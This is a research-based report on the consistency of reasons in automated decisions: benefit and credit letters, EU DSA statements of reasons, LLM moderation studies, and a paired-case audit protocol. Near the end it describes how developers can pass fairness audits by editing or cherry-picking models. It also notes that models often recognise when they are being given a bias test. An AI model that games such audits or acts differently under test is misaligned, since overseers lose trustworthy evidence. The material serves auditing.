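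Arkansas had a similar dispute over home care for older and disabled people. Nurses had used their judgment to set each person's weekly hours of help. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. State officials defended it as more consistent than the nurses. Many people lost hours, and their notices did not adequately explain why. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from cutting the plaintiffs' hours without a proper explanation. In a separate case in 2018, a state judge barred the algorithm because the agency had adopted it without properly notifying the public.

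The litigation also revealed that the software mistakenly left diabetes out of the calculation and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The algorithm was consistent in that people with the same answers got the same hours, so two recipients with diabetes could have compared their letters and found nothing wrong. If the letters had listed the conditions the software counted, either recipient could have noticed that diabetes was missing.

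*A.M.C. v. Smith* concerned Tennessee's Medicaid program, which introduced a new computer system for determining eligibility in 2019. Families who lost coverage argued that the state had ended it wrongly, sent them defective notices and denied them hearings. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled largely in their favor, finding that the state had ended people's coverage without properly considering every category under which they might qualify, and that it had violated their due process rights. The judge declared these practices unlawful and left further remedies for later.

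Tennessee's failure is serious for explanations because a person needs to qualify under only one of Medicaid's many categories. If the software never checks a category, a letter telling someone that they don't qualify for Medicaid has no sound basis, however clearly an official or a language model words it. Everyone in that category would get the same unfounded reason.

### Do the benefit rules require the same reasons for the same case?

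These courts asked whether each person could understand the decision well enough to dispute it. None of them ordered a state to give the same reasons to people with matching cases.

Other rules require consistency in the decisions themselves. SNAP has national eligibility standards. Medicaid generally requires a state to offer comparable services to people in the same eligibility group. In *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), a federal appeals court held that an agency must choose among applicants for public housing by "ascertainable standards". If many applicants are equally qualified, the agency must choose among them by a reasonable method, such as a lottery or the order in which they applied. An agency that gave a language model applicants' files and no written standard would have trouble meeting the requirement for ascertainable standards. But all these rules concern who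 gets the benefit, so they don't help Ben, who was rightly refused.

Discrimination law doesn't fill the gap. A claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause requires proof of intent to discriminate, and since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so does a private suit against a federally funded agency for race discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Benefit applicants were therefore already in much the same position as borrowers under the new Regulation B. If one ethnic group received vaguer letters by accident, its members would have to challenge the letters as inadequate notices.

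### State laws on automated decisions

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions. The original version would have required organizations to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how the AI system had contributed to it. Legislators postponed the law and then amended it before it took effect. Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that the new version applies from January 1, 2027. Banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct errors.

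Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted detailed rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules expressly extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection. They may therefore also cover a borrower's dealings with a lender after the loan is made.

Access to the data would help someone like Ben spot a record of a gift he never received. It would also let two customers check whether the bank had used the same kinds of information about each of them. But a list of every input doesn't show which ones mattered, so customers with identical data could still receive different reasons. For a refused loan, the federal duty to give the principal reasons still protects customers better than access to the data would.

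California requires explanations through regulations under its consumer privacy law. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the requirements for that technology. A consumer can then ask how the system processed their personal information to produce its output and how the business used that output in the decision. The requirements apply only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not cover a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

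The law also has large gaps for credit and benefits. It regulates businesses, so it does not apply to state or county benefits offices, and it exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what banks hold about their customers. Where the law applies, consumers get an explanation only if they ask, and only of their own case. Neither state's law gives anyone a general right to see how the system explained the same decision to someone else.

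## What do platforms tell people whose posts they remove?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer than any of these laws to letting people compare explanations. A platform that restricts someone's post must send them a *statement of reasons* and put a copy in a public database. Eight large social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, 2026). But the copies leave out the post, so a reader can't tell whether two people who posted the same thing got the same reason.

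### What must a statement contain?

Article 17 of the DSA covers more than removals. A company also owes a statement if it demotes a post, stops someone's payments or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the statement must cover:

- (a) what the company did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
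- (b) the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on a complaint or on its own initiative;
- (c) any use of software to find the post or to make the decision;
- (d) if it considers the post illegal, which law applies and why;
- (e) if the post breaks its terms, which term applies and why;
- (f) how to challenge the decision.

Items (b), (d) and (e) together make up the ground. They apply whether a person or a program decides, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

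The information must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and reasonably allow the person to use the available means of redress. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the Act sets no benchmark for this, so each company in effect decides how specific to be.

The link to redress rules out statements that are too vague to contest. Suppose Ana advertises a secondhand e-cigarette and the platform takes the advert down. "Your post violated our policies" doesn't tell her whether to argue that the terms allow e-cigarettes or that the software mistook hers for something else. Language models make individual explanations easier to write, which weakens the objection that a company removing millions of posts can't reasonably write to each person.

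Article 17 does not require a company to give two people the same reason for removing the same post. Article 14 comes closest because it requires companies to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, but it covers enforcement, not the explanation.

### What does the public database record?

Article 24(5) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires platforms to submit their statements of reasons to a public database "without undue delay" and without personal data. The database opened in September 2023 with the largest platforms, and the duty has covered other platforms since February 2024 (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, *The DSA Transparency Database*, 2023). Micro and small companies are exempt.

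Each entry follows a form with 35 fields. The main ones might look like this for Ana's advert (the entry is invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Post disabled |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms |
| Main category, one of 17 | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products |
| More specific category (optional) | Blank |
| Link to the rule | Blank |
| Explanation and facts, in free text | "This content violates our policies." |
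| Did software detect the post? | Yes |
| Did software make the decision? | Fully |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the database contains neither the post nor the person's options for redress. Stanford CIS (2023) noted that the ban on personal data also excludes any web address that could identify the account holder. Platforms also don't have to record what happened on appeal, so Stanford CIS compared the database to a collection of first-instance judgments without the appeals.

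Comparing entries shows little about consistency unless the reader can also see the posts. Two entries that both say "hate speech" might concern a threat and a news report quoting it, in which case the two people should have received different explanations. Entries with different categories might also concern the same photograph.

Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data that platforms don't publish, which could fill this gap. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, propose using that access to collect the original posts, classify them with software, and compare the results with the filed statements. But some mismatches would be false alarms because the database's categories overlap.

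### How much do the statements explain?

Kaushal and colleagues (2024), whose estimate Ranucci and colleagues cite, found that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms and not on a law. These statements can still name a specific category, such as the protection of minors, because the ground for a decision and its category are separate fields. Ranucci and colleagues sometimes write as if the figure measured the use of a catch-all category.

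Other evidence shows that the statements are vague. Kaushal and colleagues found that the free text was often formulaic and machine-generated. Another study, cited by Ranucci and colleagues, found that nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the minimum category. According to Tessa and colleagues, platforms rarely fill in the link to the rule and mostly leave out the explanation of why content is illegal.

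A link to the relevant clause in a platform's terms wouldn't always give people a more specific reason. Eßer and Spanakis (2025) matched 100 TikTok statements with clauses in TikTok's terms and found that both were often broad.

These studies examined database entries, not the messages people received. Someone who sees a notice beside their removed post at least knows which post it concerns, so they may learn more from the same words than a reader of the database would. The entry and the message may also come from different systems. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) cites Instagram's risk assessment, in which the company acknowledges that it generates some database records afterward from logs instead of taking them directly from the moderation process.

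### Two accurate labels for one removal

Suppose Ben posts the same e-cigarette advert as Ana and the platform removes both. It files Ana's under "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" and Ben's under "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ben's label is also accurate, because the listed examples for that residual category include goods that the platform doesn't permit.

Ranucci and colleagues found this overlap in the form itself. The residual category also lists age restrictions, which overlap with the protection of minors. More generally, anything a platform's terms prohibit also violates those terms, so a moderator can nearly always choose between a specific label and the residual one, and there is no rule for which to prefer.

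To see how often this might happen, the researchers had GPT-4.1 sort passages from 447 policy documents of 31 services into the 17 categories. The model used the residual category more than any other, 1,330 times (21.4% of its labels). It often also gave the same passage a specific category, such as scams (352 times) or intellectual property (313 times).

These counts are weak evidence because most of the classifier's labels didn't match a human reader's in a check of 75 passages. The reader, one of the researchers, has no formal legal training. Only about 30% of the labels matched overall, and 12% matched for the residual category. The classifier or the reader may have been wrong, or the categories may be too unclear for anyone to apply reliably. The overlap in the form doesn't depend on these labels, since anyone can read the definitions.

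The study also covered the platforms' rules, not their decisions, so it shows that two people could get different accurate labels for the same post, but not how often this happens.

### Platforms fill in the same form differently

Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the reports that the same eight platforms published about their moderation. Since July 2025 these reports have followed a common EU template, so the totals should roughly agree. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, in the second half of 2025:

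| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

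The researchers can't tell whether the gaps come from missing statements or from different ways of counting. X files statements only about illegal content, so outsiders can't read an explanation for any of the 20.9 million actions it reported under its own terms.

Platforms also differ in how they report a post that breaks both the law and their terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest report such posts as breaches of their terms. Only Snapchat systematically used a field that also flags illegality, in 28.9% of cases. If the messages to users follow the same pattern, someone on LinkedIn may learn only that their post broke the platform's terms, and repost it elsewhere without knowing that it is illegal.

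Some of the platforms' answers about automation are hard to believe. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without software, although it usually acted on the same day the post appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't mark any statement as fully automated. TikTok marked 91% of its statements that way. So if software removes someone's post, they might be told so on TikTok but not on Instagram.

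Some entries also arrive late. The median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, although the European Commission says the database tracks decisions "in almost real-time".

Sekwenz and colleagues found similar mismatches in earlier data from Instagram. In one reporting period, Instagram's report listed 18.0 million account terminations and the database listed 12.6 million. In the next, the report listed 18.5 million and the database 23.7 million. Part of the mismatch may be due to terminology, since Instagram's reports refer to terminations and its database entries to restrictions. The researchers tested whether Instagram's records agree with each other, but did not examine whether two users got the same reason.

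### Do models that apply the same policy cite the same rules?

A language model could write more specific statements by reading the post and quoting the rule it breaks. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how often different models chose the same rules for 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that attaches labels such as "rude" or "sexual" to posts.

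Bluesky currently uses a commercial classifier to score each image, and adds a label when the score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.90 for sexual activity. The researchers instead gave each model a written policy of 177 rules, partly reconstructed because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow. The model chose one of 11 labels, including "no moderation". In a second message, the researchers asked it to explain the choice in two or three sentences and copy out the passages it had relied on.

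The closest comparison covers 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labeled. Two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. With 11 labels, that means they gave the same label to about four posts in five. Two of the researchers who reviewed these posts by hand didn't do much better, disagreeing on 163 of them.

The researchers then counted how often each model cited each rule. They compared the counts by rank correlation, where 1 means both models rank the rules in the same order, and by divergence, where 0 means both models cite each rule equally often.

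| Models | Posts | Rank correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | Same label | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | Different labels | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 | Same label | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 | Different labels | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The figures for posts with the same label compare how often each model cited each rule overall. The study doesn't report how often two models cited the same rule for the same post, so similar totals don't show that each person would get the same reason from both models. Suppose both models label Ana's and Ben's posts as rude. The first model cites the definition of rudeness to Ana and the rule against harassment to Ben, and the second does the reverse. Each model has cited each rule once, so the totals match, but Ana and Ben would each get a different reason if the platform switched models.

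When the labels differed, the models had often flagged the same problem under different rules. Gemma 4 labeled a crude sexual insult about Christ as intolerance toward a religious group, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it as rude. Bluesky would label the post in both cases, but the post's author would be told either that they had attacked a religion or that they had used bad language, and would need a different defense for each. Two of the researchers judged which model had the better decision and the better supporting rules each time the models disagreed, and they agreed only a little more than expected by chance (0.27 and 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

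A single model's decisions were more consistent. When the researchers gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 more or less detail about the policy, at least 95% of their decisions on whether to flag a post stayed the same. But the test used random posts, and human reviewers considered only 2.7% of them unsafe, so a model that almost never flagged anything would also have scored well.

The study didn't run the same post through the same model twice or reword a post slightly, so it can't show how much two users of one platform would be affected. The models also cited rules only after deciding, so the citations may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

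### How often do human moderators disagree?

Volunteer moderators on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, often overrule each other or the bots they use. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 forums over the five years to November 2022. About one in seven decisions was part of a dispute, meaning that at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same item. Nearly half of these disputes involved a bot.

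The true level of disagreement could be higher or lower. A dispute appears in the data only if a second moderator looked at the case, and moderators may be more likely to recheck doubtful ones. The forums had also chosen to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial.

Moderators disputed some rules far more than others. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Breaches of formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, made up almost 11% of undisputed cases and caused few disputes.

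These disputes are about whether to remove something, not why. The logs contained a reason that the researchers could interpret for only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments. Some of those reasons were consistently wrong. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" and cited a ban on transgender topics, because its filter looked for the letters "tren". Everyone who used that word there could have received the same false explanation.

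### Has anyone enforced Article 17?

The European Commission had not disclosed any specific breach of Article 17 by July 2025, according to Sekwenz and colleagues. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid checkmarks, X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Proceedings it opened against Meta in 2024 are more relevant to Article 17. They cover the visibility of political content, and a platform that demotes someone's post for breaking its rules must give that person a statement of reasons.

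Users can also sue. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had breached Article 17 by restricting the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without properly telling him why. The court looked only at what X had told him and didn't need to ask what X told other people in his position.

### Uniform statements or specific ones?

A platform that sends everyone the message "This content violates our policies" is consistent, but nobody can use that message to contest a removal. An AI-generated statement could name the rule and the offending words, as Article 17 requires. But it could also name a different rule when the platform changes models, and perhaps when someone else posts the same thing. The size of the second risk is unknown because none of these studies compared the statements two people received for the same post.

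Better database fields would reduce the conflict. Ranucci and colleagues want platforms to record what kind of rule they enforced. Like Trujillo and colleagues, they also want more of the informative fields to be mandatory. A mandatory field for the exact clause would settle the ground for the decision before a language model wrote the statement, as in the process suggested earlier for benefits letters. Researchers have also used language models to match existing statements with clauses, but that only produces a plausible guess about which rule the platform applied.

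When several clauses apply to a post, the platform would still need a rule for choosing among them, such as always citing the most specific. Such a rule would not make two moderators agree on whether a joke is rude, but the platform could at least record which words it objected to.

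## How can an auditor test consistency across sessions?

To find out whether people with the same case get the same reasons, an auditor can run a *paired-case test*. The auditor submits a case in two separate sessions, changing only a detail that should not matter, and checks whether the decision, the ground or the wording changes. Reasons can also differ when the two submissions are identical, so the auditor needs to measure how often that happens, which is the *repeat-run baseline*.

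### A protocol for paired cases

1. Choose the cases. An auditor can invent them from published rules, as *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* did, and will then know every ground that applies to each one. Real cases are messier but closer to what people send. Priest used complaints that consumers had agreed to publish. A good set has refusals with one ground, refusals with several, approvals, and cases close to the limit, where results vary most.
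2. Change one irrelevant thing, such as the writing style, the name, the language or the earlier chat history. If two things change at once, the auditor can't tell which of them mattered. One name or style per group isn't enough either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a test of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, so the apparent bias could even change direction with the cue.
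3. Run each case at least three times: as written, again unchanged, and with the irrelevant change. Each run needs a new session with the settings that real applicants get. The auditor should shuffle the order, so that an update to the model partway through affects all three versions alike, and make sure the provider isn't answering the repeat from a stored copy.
4. Change facts that should matter. If Ana's income drops to $1,600, her refusal should become an approval. If Ben sends his proof of rent, that ground should disappear from his letter and the income should stay. Without this step, a system that sent everyone the same letter would get a perfect score.
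5. Map each letter to reason codes. The list needs a code for every ground in the rules, plus "no ground given" and "ground not in the rules". The fact belongs beside the code, as in "income over limit, $2,000". Whoever does the coding should not know which version of the case produced the letter, and people should check a random sample.
6. Compare decisions, grounds and wording separately.

An auditor who rewrites a text in another style also needs to test a version reworded in the original style. Priest found that any rewording changed the results about as much as a change of social style did, so an auditor who compared styles only with exact repeats could mistake the effect of rewording for an effect of style. When testing names, the equivalent baseline is a comparison between two names from the same group, which Veldanda's study lacked.

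The auditor should never show the model both versions of a case together. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, models ranked four applications that were identical except for one detail (a name, a hobby or a neighborhood), and tied them every time. Asked afterward what the request was for, they volunteered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the comparison was hidden among applications of varying quality, that fell to 2%.

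The auditor must also use the same cases for every version. The same researchers thought for a while that rewording their instructions had reversed a racial gap. But the two groups had received different applications, and correcting for this reduced the apparent effect from 0.32 to 0.01.

### How to measure a difference in grounds

For decisions, the auditor counts the share of pairs with different outcomes. For grounds, each letter becomes a set of codes, and there are two simple measures. The *mismatch rate* is the share of pairs whose sets are not identical. The *Jaccard overlap* is the number of codes that appear in both letters divided by the number that appear in either (one minus the Jaccard distance used earlier for Alice's lists). Three pairs of letters about Ben's case show how they differ:

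| One letter | The other letter | Mismatch? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, proof of rent | Income, proof of rent | No | 1 |
| Income, proof of rent | Income | Yes | 0.5 |
| Income | Proof of rent | Yes | 0 |

The mismatch rate is two in three and the average overlap is 0.5. The mismatch rate suits benefit rules, where leaving out one ground can lead to a second refusal. Overlap is better for lists of scored factors, where a change in the third factor matters less than a completely different list.

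Either figure can look good by chance. If an agency bases 80% of its refusals on income and 20% on missing documents, two letters about unrelated people will cite the same ground 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If agreement is 91% and chance alone would produce 68%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when one answer dominates. The two models that checked Priest's rewrites for changed facts agreed on 84.5% of them, but kappa was only 0.16 because both nearly always output "no".

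Overlap scores need a similar reference point. Hwang and colleagues compared their SHAP lists with randomized rankings. A simpler method is to pair each letter with one from an unrelated case and compute the overlap again. Two lists of three factors, each drawn at random from the same 16, would overlap by 0.12 on average.

The most useful figure for a paired-case test is the *excess variation*:

excess variation = mismatch across styles − mismatch on repeats

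If 9% of pairs mismatch across styles and 6% mismatch on repeats, the change of style added 3 percentage points. The 6% is also a problem in itself, because those people got different reasons for identical inputs. The auditor should measure the baseline on the system under test rather than borrow one. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compared results from 11 models with a single noise baseline of 5%, and every demographic flip rate fell below it. But for a system that changes its answer on only 1% of repeats, a flip rate of 4% would be a real effect.

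Comparing wording is useful only in pairs with the same decision and the same ground. Length and reading level are easy to compute, but a checklist of whether the letter gives the rule, the figure and the document to send is closer to what people need. Here too, signed differences show gaps between groups, and absolute differences show instability only after the auditor subtracts the average absolute difference between repeats.

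### How many cases does the test need?

Take the same rates, 6% on repeats and 9% across styles, from 300 independent pairs of each kind. That is 18 mismatches against 27. The 95% interval for the excess is

3 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/300 + 0.09 × 0.91/300) × 100 = 3 ± 4.2 percentage points.

The true excess could be from about −1 to 7 points, so the auditor can't tell whether style matters. With 1,500 pairs of each kind, the margin of error shrinks to 1.9 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 5. The auditor could then tell that style matters, but not whether the effect is trivial or serious. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 5,300 pairs of each kind.

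Using the same cases for both comparisons often reduces the margin of error, because a case with two nearly tied grounds tends to mismatch both on a repeat and across styles. Suppose that 4% of 300 cases mismatch in both comparisons, 5% only across styles and 2% only on the repeat. The mismatch rates are still 9% across styles and 6% on the repeat, but the margin of error on the difference between them falls from 4.2 points to about 3.

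An auditor learns much more from adding cases than from adding versions of the same case. Priest's 36 versions of a complaint make 630 pairs, but because they all come from one complaint, treating them as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Priest instead repeatedly drew whole complaints at random, with replacement, recomputed the result for each sample, and based the interval on how much the results varied.

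An auditor who finds no mismatches in 300 pairs can rule out mismatch rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. If 1% of all pairs mismatched, a sample of 300 would still contain no mismatches about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). In a program that makes a million decisions, a 1% rate could mean that 10,000 people would have received different reasons in another session.

### When is a difference small enough?

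An auditor who finds no significant difference may simply have tested too few cases. In *equivalence testing*, the auditor instead first sets the largest acceptable excess in the mismatch rate, and the system passes only if the data rule out anything larger. With a limit of 2 percentage points and 1,500 pairs of each kind, mismatch rates of 6.0% and 6.5% would just pass, because the upper end of the one-sided 95% interval is 1.95 points. With 300 pairs of each kind and the same rates, the upper end is about 3.8 points, so the result is inconclusive.

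*The Audit Decides the Verdict* shows how much data an auditor can need to rule out a penalty of a given size. The researchers set their limit for ranking at 0.067 positions, the largest gap in an earlier study. Their first interval for hiring was far too wide to exclude a penalty of that size, so they added 12,000 candidate slots, which brought the largest plausible penalty down to 0.052. In lending and medical triage, the test remained too imprecise to show whether there was a penalty of 0.067.

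They also tested whether their method could detect disparities by planting some of known size in the triage rankings. It recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but couldn't distinguish the smaller estimate from zero. An auditor of letters could do something similar by swapping the ground in a known number of them and counting how many of the swaps the coding step catches.

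A thorough audit makes many comparisons. Three outcomes, four irrelevant changes and three benefit programs already give 36. At the usual 5% level, 36 independent tests of a perfectly consistent system would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, which both Priest and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used, deals with this in three steps:

1. Sort the 36 p-values from smallest to largest.
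2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/36, the next with 0.05 × 2/36, and so on.
3. Find the last one that is below its limit, and count it and everything before it as findings.

On average, at most about 5% of the findings will then be false alarms.

The auditor should put the plan on record before seeing any results, because no correction helps if the analysis is chosen afterwards. The plan should list the cases, the number of runs, the code list, the comparisons and the acceptable excess. Priest did this for the main hypotheses but set the limits for a "small" gap only after seeing the results, and so describes them as benchmarks, not tests. Priest also recorded a digital fingerprint of the sample, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor who publishes only the fingerprint can keep the cases secret from the vendor and later prove that they were fixed in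 advance.

### When a language model codes the letters

With 1,500 cases and three runs each, an audit produces 4,500 letters to code. A language model will usually do the coding, and it makes mistakes. If it miscodes 3% of letters at random, nearly 6% of pairs with identical grounds will appear to mismatch, and that alone could produce the whole repeat-run baseline in the example.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction that needs two error rates from a sample that people have also labeled. Applied to pairs of letters, these are the *catch rate*, the share of true mismatches that the model flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of true matches that it flags anyway:

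true mismatch = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If a check catches 90% of true mismatches and wrongly flags 5% of matches, a true mismatch rate of 6% will be measured as 10.1%. The auditor can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate: (10.1 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 6%.

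Subtracting the mismatch rate on repeats removes much of the error without any formula. A true mismatch rate of 9% would be measured as 12.65%, so the measured excess over repeats would be 2.55 points instead of the true 3. But this works only if the model errs equally often on both kinds of pair. Suppose differences in style raise its false-alarm rate to 8%. Then a system whose true mismatch rate is 6% for both kinds would measure 10.1% on repeats and 12.9% across styles, and the auditor would report an excess of almost 3 points that doesn't exist. The human-checked sample therefore has to include both kinds of pair.

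The human-checked sample also has to be large. With 200 human-checked pairs that truly match, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate alone adds about 3 percentage points either way to the corrected figure, however many letters the model has coded. The problem is worse when mismatches are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of posts. If the labeling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless posts, about half of the posts it flags are false alarms.

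An applicant's writing style can also mislead the coder. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that typos and informal spelling made language models report more bias in the texts they were judging, although the extra reports may reflect real bias that the models had previously missed. The coder should therefore see only the letter, not the applicant's message.

The choice of coder can change the result, so it belongs in the registered plan. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that in 94.4% of comparisons with no true difference, at least one of the tested combinations of labeling model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Repeating the analysis with a second coder, also named in advance, makes such a false positive harder to obtain.

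People make coding errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the auditor treats human labels as the truth, the model's error rates only measure how often it disagrees with the labeler. Two people should code the sample independently and settle their disagreements before anyone uses it to grade the model.

### Outside testing and stored files

The protocol so far treats the system as a box that takes in cases and returns letters. An auditor inside the organization can also read what it actually sent. Each approach misses something:

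| | Outside testing | Audit of stored files |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical cases | Yes | Rarely |
| Letters that real people received | No | Yes |
| Edits by staff | No | Yes, if the agency keeps drafts |
| The ground recorded for the decision | Usually not | Yes, if the agency stores it |
| People who gave up before applying | No | No |

A paired test alone can't catch a system that gives everyone the same false reason, so it helps a great deal to have the recorded ground for each decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* explains that Congress required lenders to give reasons partly to discourage discrimination, and that a lender could defeat that purpose by citing something innocuous when the real ground was a protected trait. An auditor can detect this by comparing the lender's letter with the record, if the record is accurate.

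The US food assistance program already has a large file audit of this kind. States review samples of cases in which they denied, ended or suspended benefits, and count an error if the decision, notice, procedure or timing was wrong. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* puts the national error rate for fiscal year 2023 at 44.5%. The decision was inaccurate in 17% of cases. The notice was inaccurate in 18%, and in 15% it was not specific, clear or understandable. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a 2024 rate of 43.81%, with states ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia.

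The review checks the decision and the explanation separately, as a consistency audit should. Connecticut lists the accuracy of the eligibility reason and the accuracy of the notice's content as separate checks. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* counts a case as an error if the notice is unclear or doesn't match the file, even when the denial was correct.

But reviewers compare each file with the rules, not with other files. If Ana's letter cites only her income and Ben's only his missing proof, both could pass. The real cause of a refusal can also be missing from the file. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, gives the example of an applicant who can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, and whose file then records a proper denial for failing to complete it.

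To compare files with each other, the auditor has to find pairs that are alike under the rule, since no two real cases are identical. For Ana and Ben it could work like this:

1. Take all decisions, approvals included, from a period when the rules and the software did not change.
2. Match people on the facts that the rule uses: household size, whether income is above the limit, and which documents arrived. Incomes of $2,000 and $2,050 are equivalent if both are over the limit, though each letter should give its own figure.
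3. Leave the reason code out of the matching. Otherwise the auditor would pair only people who got the same reason, and find perfect consistency.
4. Compare the decisions and codes within each pair.

Some mismatches will come from facts that aren't in any data field, such as a hospital stay mentioned only in a note. To test whether language matters despite these, the auditor can compare the mismatch rate for English-Spanish pairs of letters with a baseline rate for English-English pairs. If the cases are matched equally closely in both sets, the errors from imperfect matching roughly cancel out.

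Cases are harder to match when decisions are scored, because every factor moves the score a little. Replaying stored cases works better for these decisions and for any that involved a language model. The auditor resubmits an old file to the version of the system that decided it, once unchanged and once with a different name or style, so that the two cases differ only in that detail. The organization must have kept the full prompt and the model version.

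Privacy limits these tests. Benefit files contain incomes, illnesses and family details, and chat histories may contain anything. Removing names isn't always enough. The regulator that published Priest's complaints strips out personal information first, but acknowledges that some risk of identifying people remains. The auditor may also need names and languages to compare groups. One compromise is to run the analysis on the agency's computers and take away only counts, with small groups merged.

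### Passing the audit without being consistent

An organization can pass a fair test and still use a system that gives inconsistent reasons. The simplest way this happens is that the organization changes the system after the test, often without meaning to. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* warns that a result applies only to the format tested, so a model that passed when it rated applications one at a time may behave differently when it ranks them.

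Even the software used to run a model can change the result of an audit. Zhang and Chu tested whether a model with 24 billion parameters selected men and women equally. The gap was 5.7 points with precise arithmetic, above the limit of 5, and 4.2 points with faster 8-bit software, so only the 8-bit version passed. But that version selected more people overall, and it also failed when they held the number selected constant, so they don't conclude that it is fairer. They propose that auditors declare in advance which technical setups they will accept and report the range of results across them.

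A developer can also pick a model because it passes the test. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied how someone can use the freedom to choose among equally accurate models. One method is to train many models normally and keep whichever gives the desired result. The other is to edit the numbers inside a finished model so that one person's decision flips and everyone else's stays the same. The edit worked for nearly everyone in four standard datasets on credit, income and crime.

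Searching was less powerful but still effective. In data on 1,899 home-equity credit applicants, the researchers could reverse the decision for 12.8% of applicants by choosing a model whose prediction error was within 1% of the original's. Requiring the model to do well on four further measures, including a comparison between groups, reduced that share only to 9.3%. In the German loan data, the share fell from 48.5% to 35.0%.

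Whether an auditor would notice depends on what the auditor can see:

| The auditor gets | An edited model | A model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the chance to submit test cases | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

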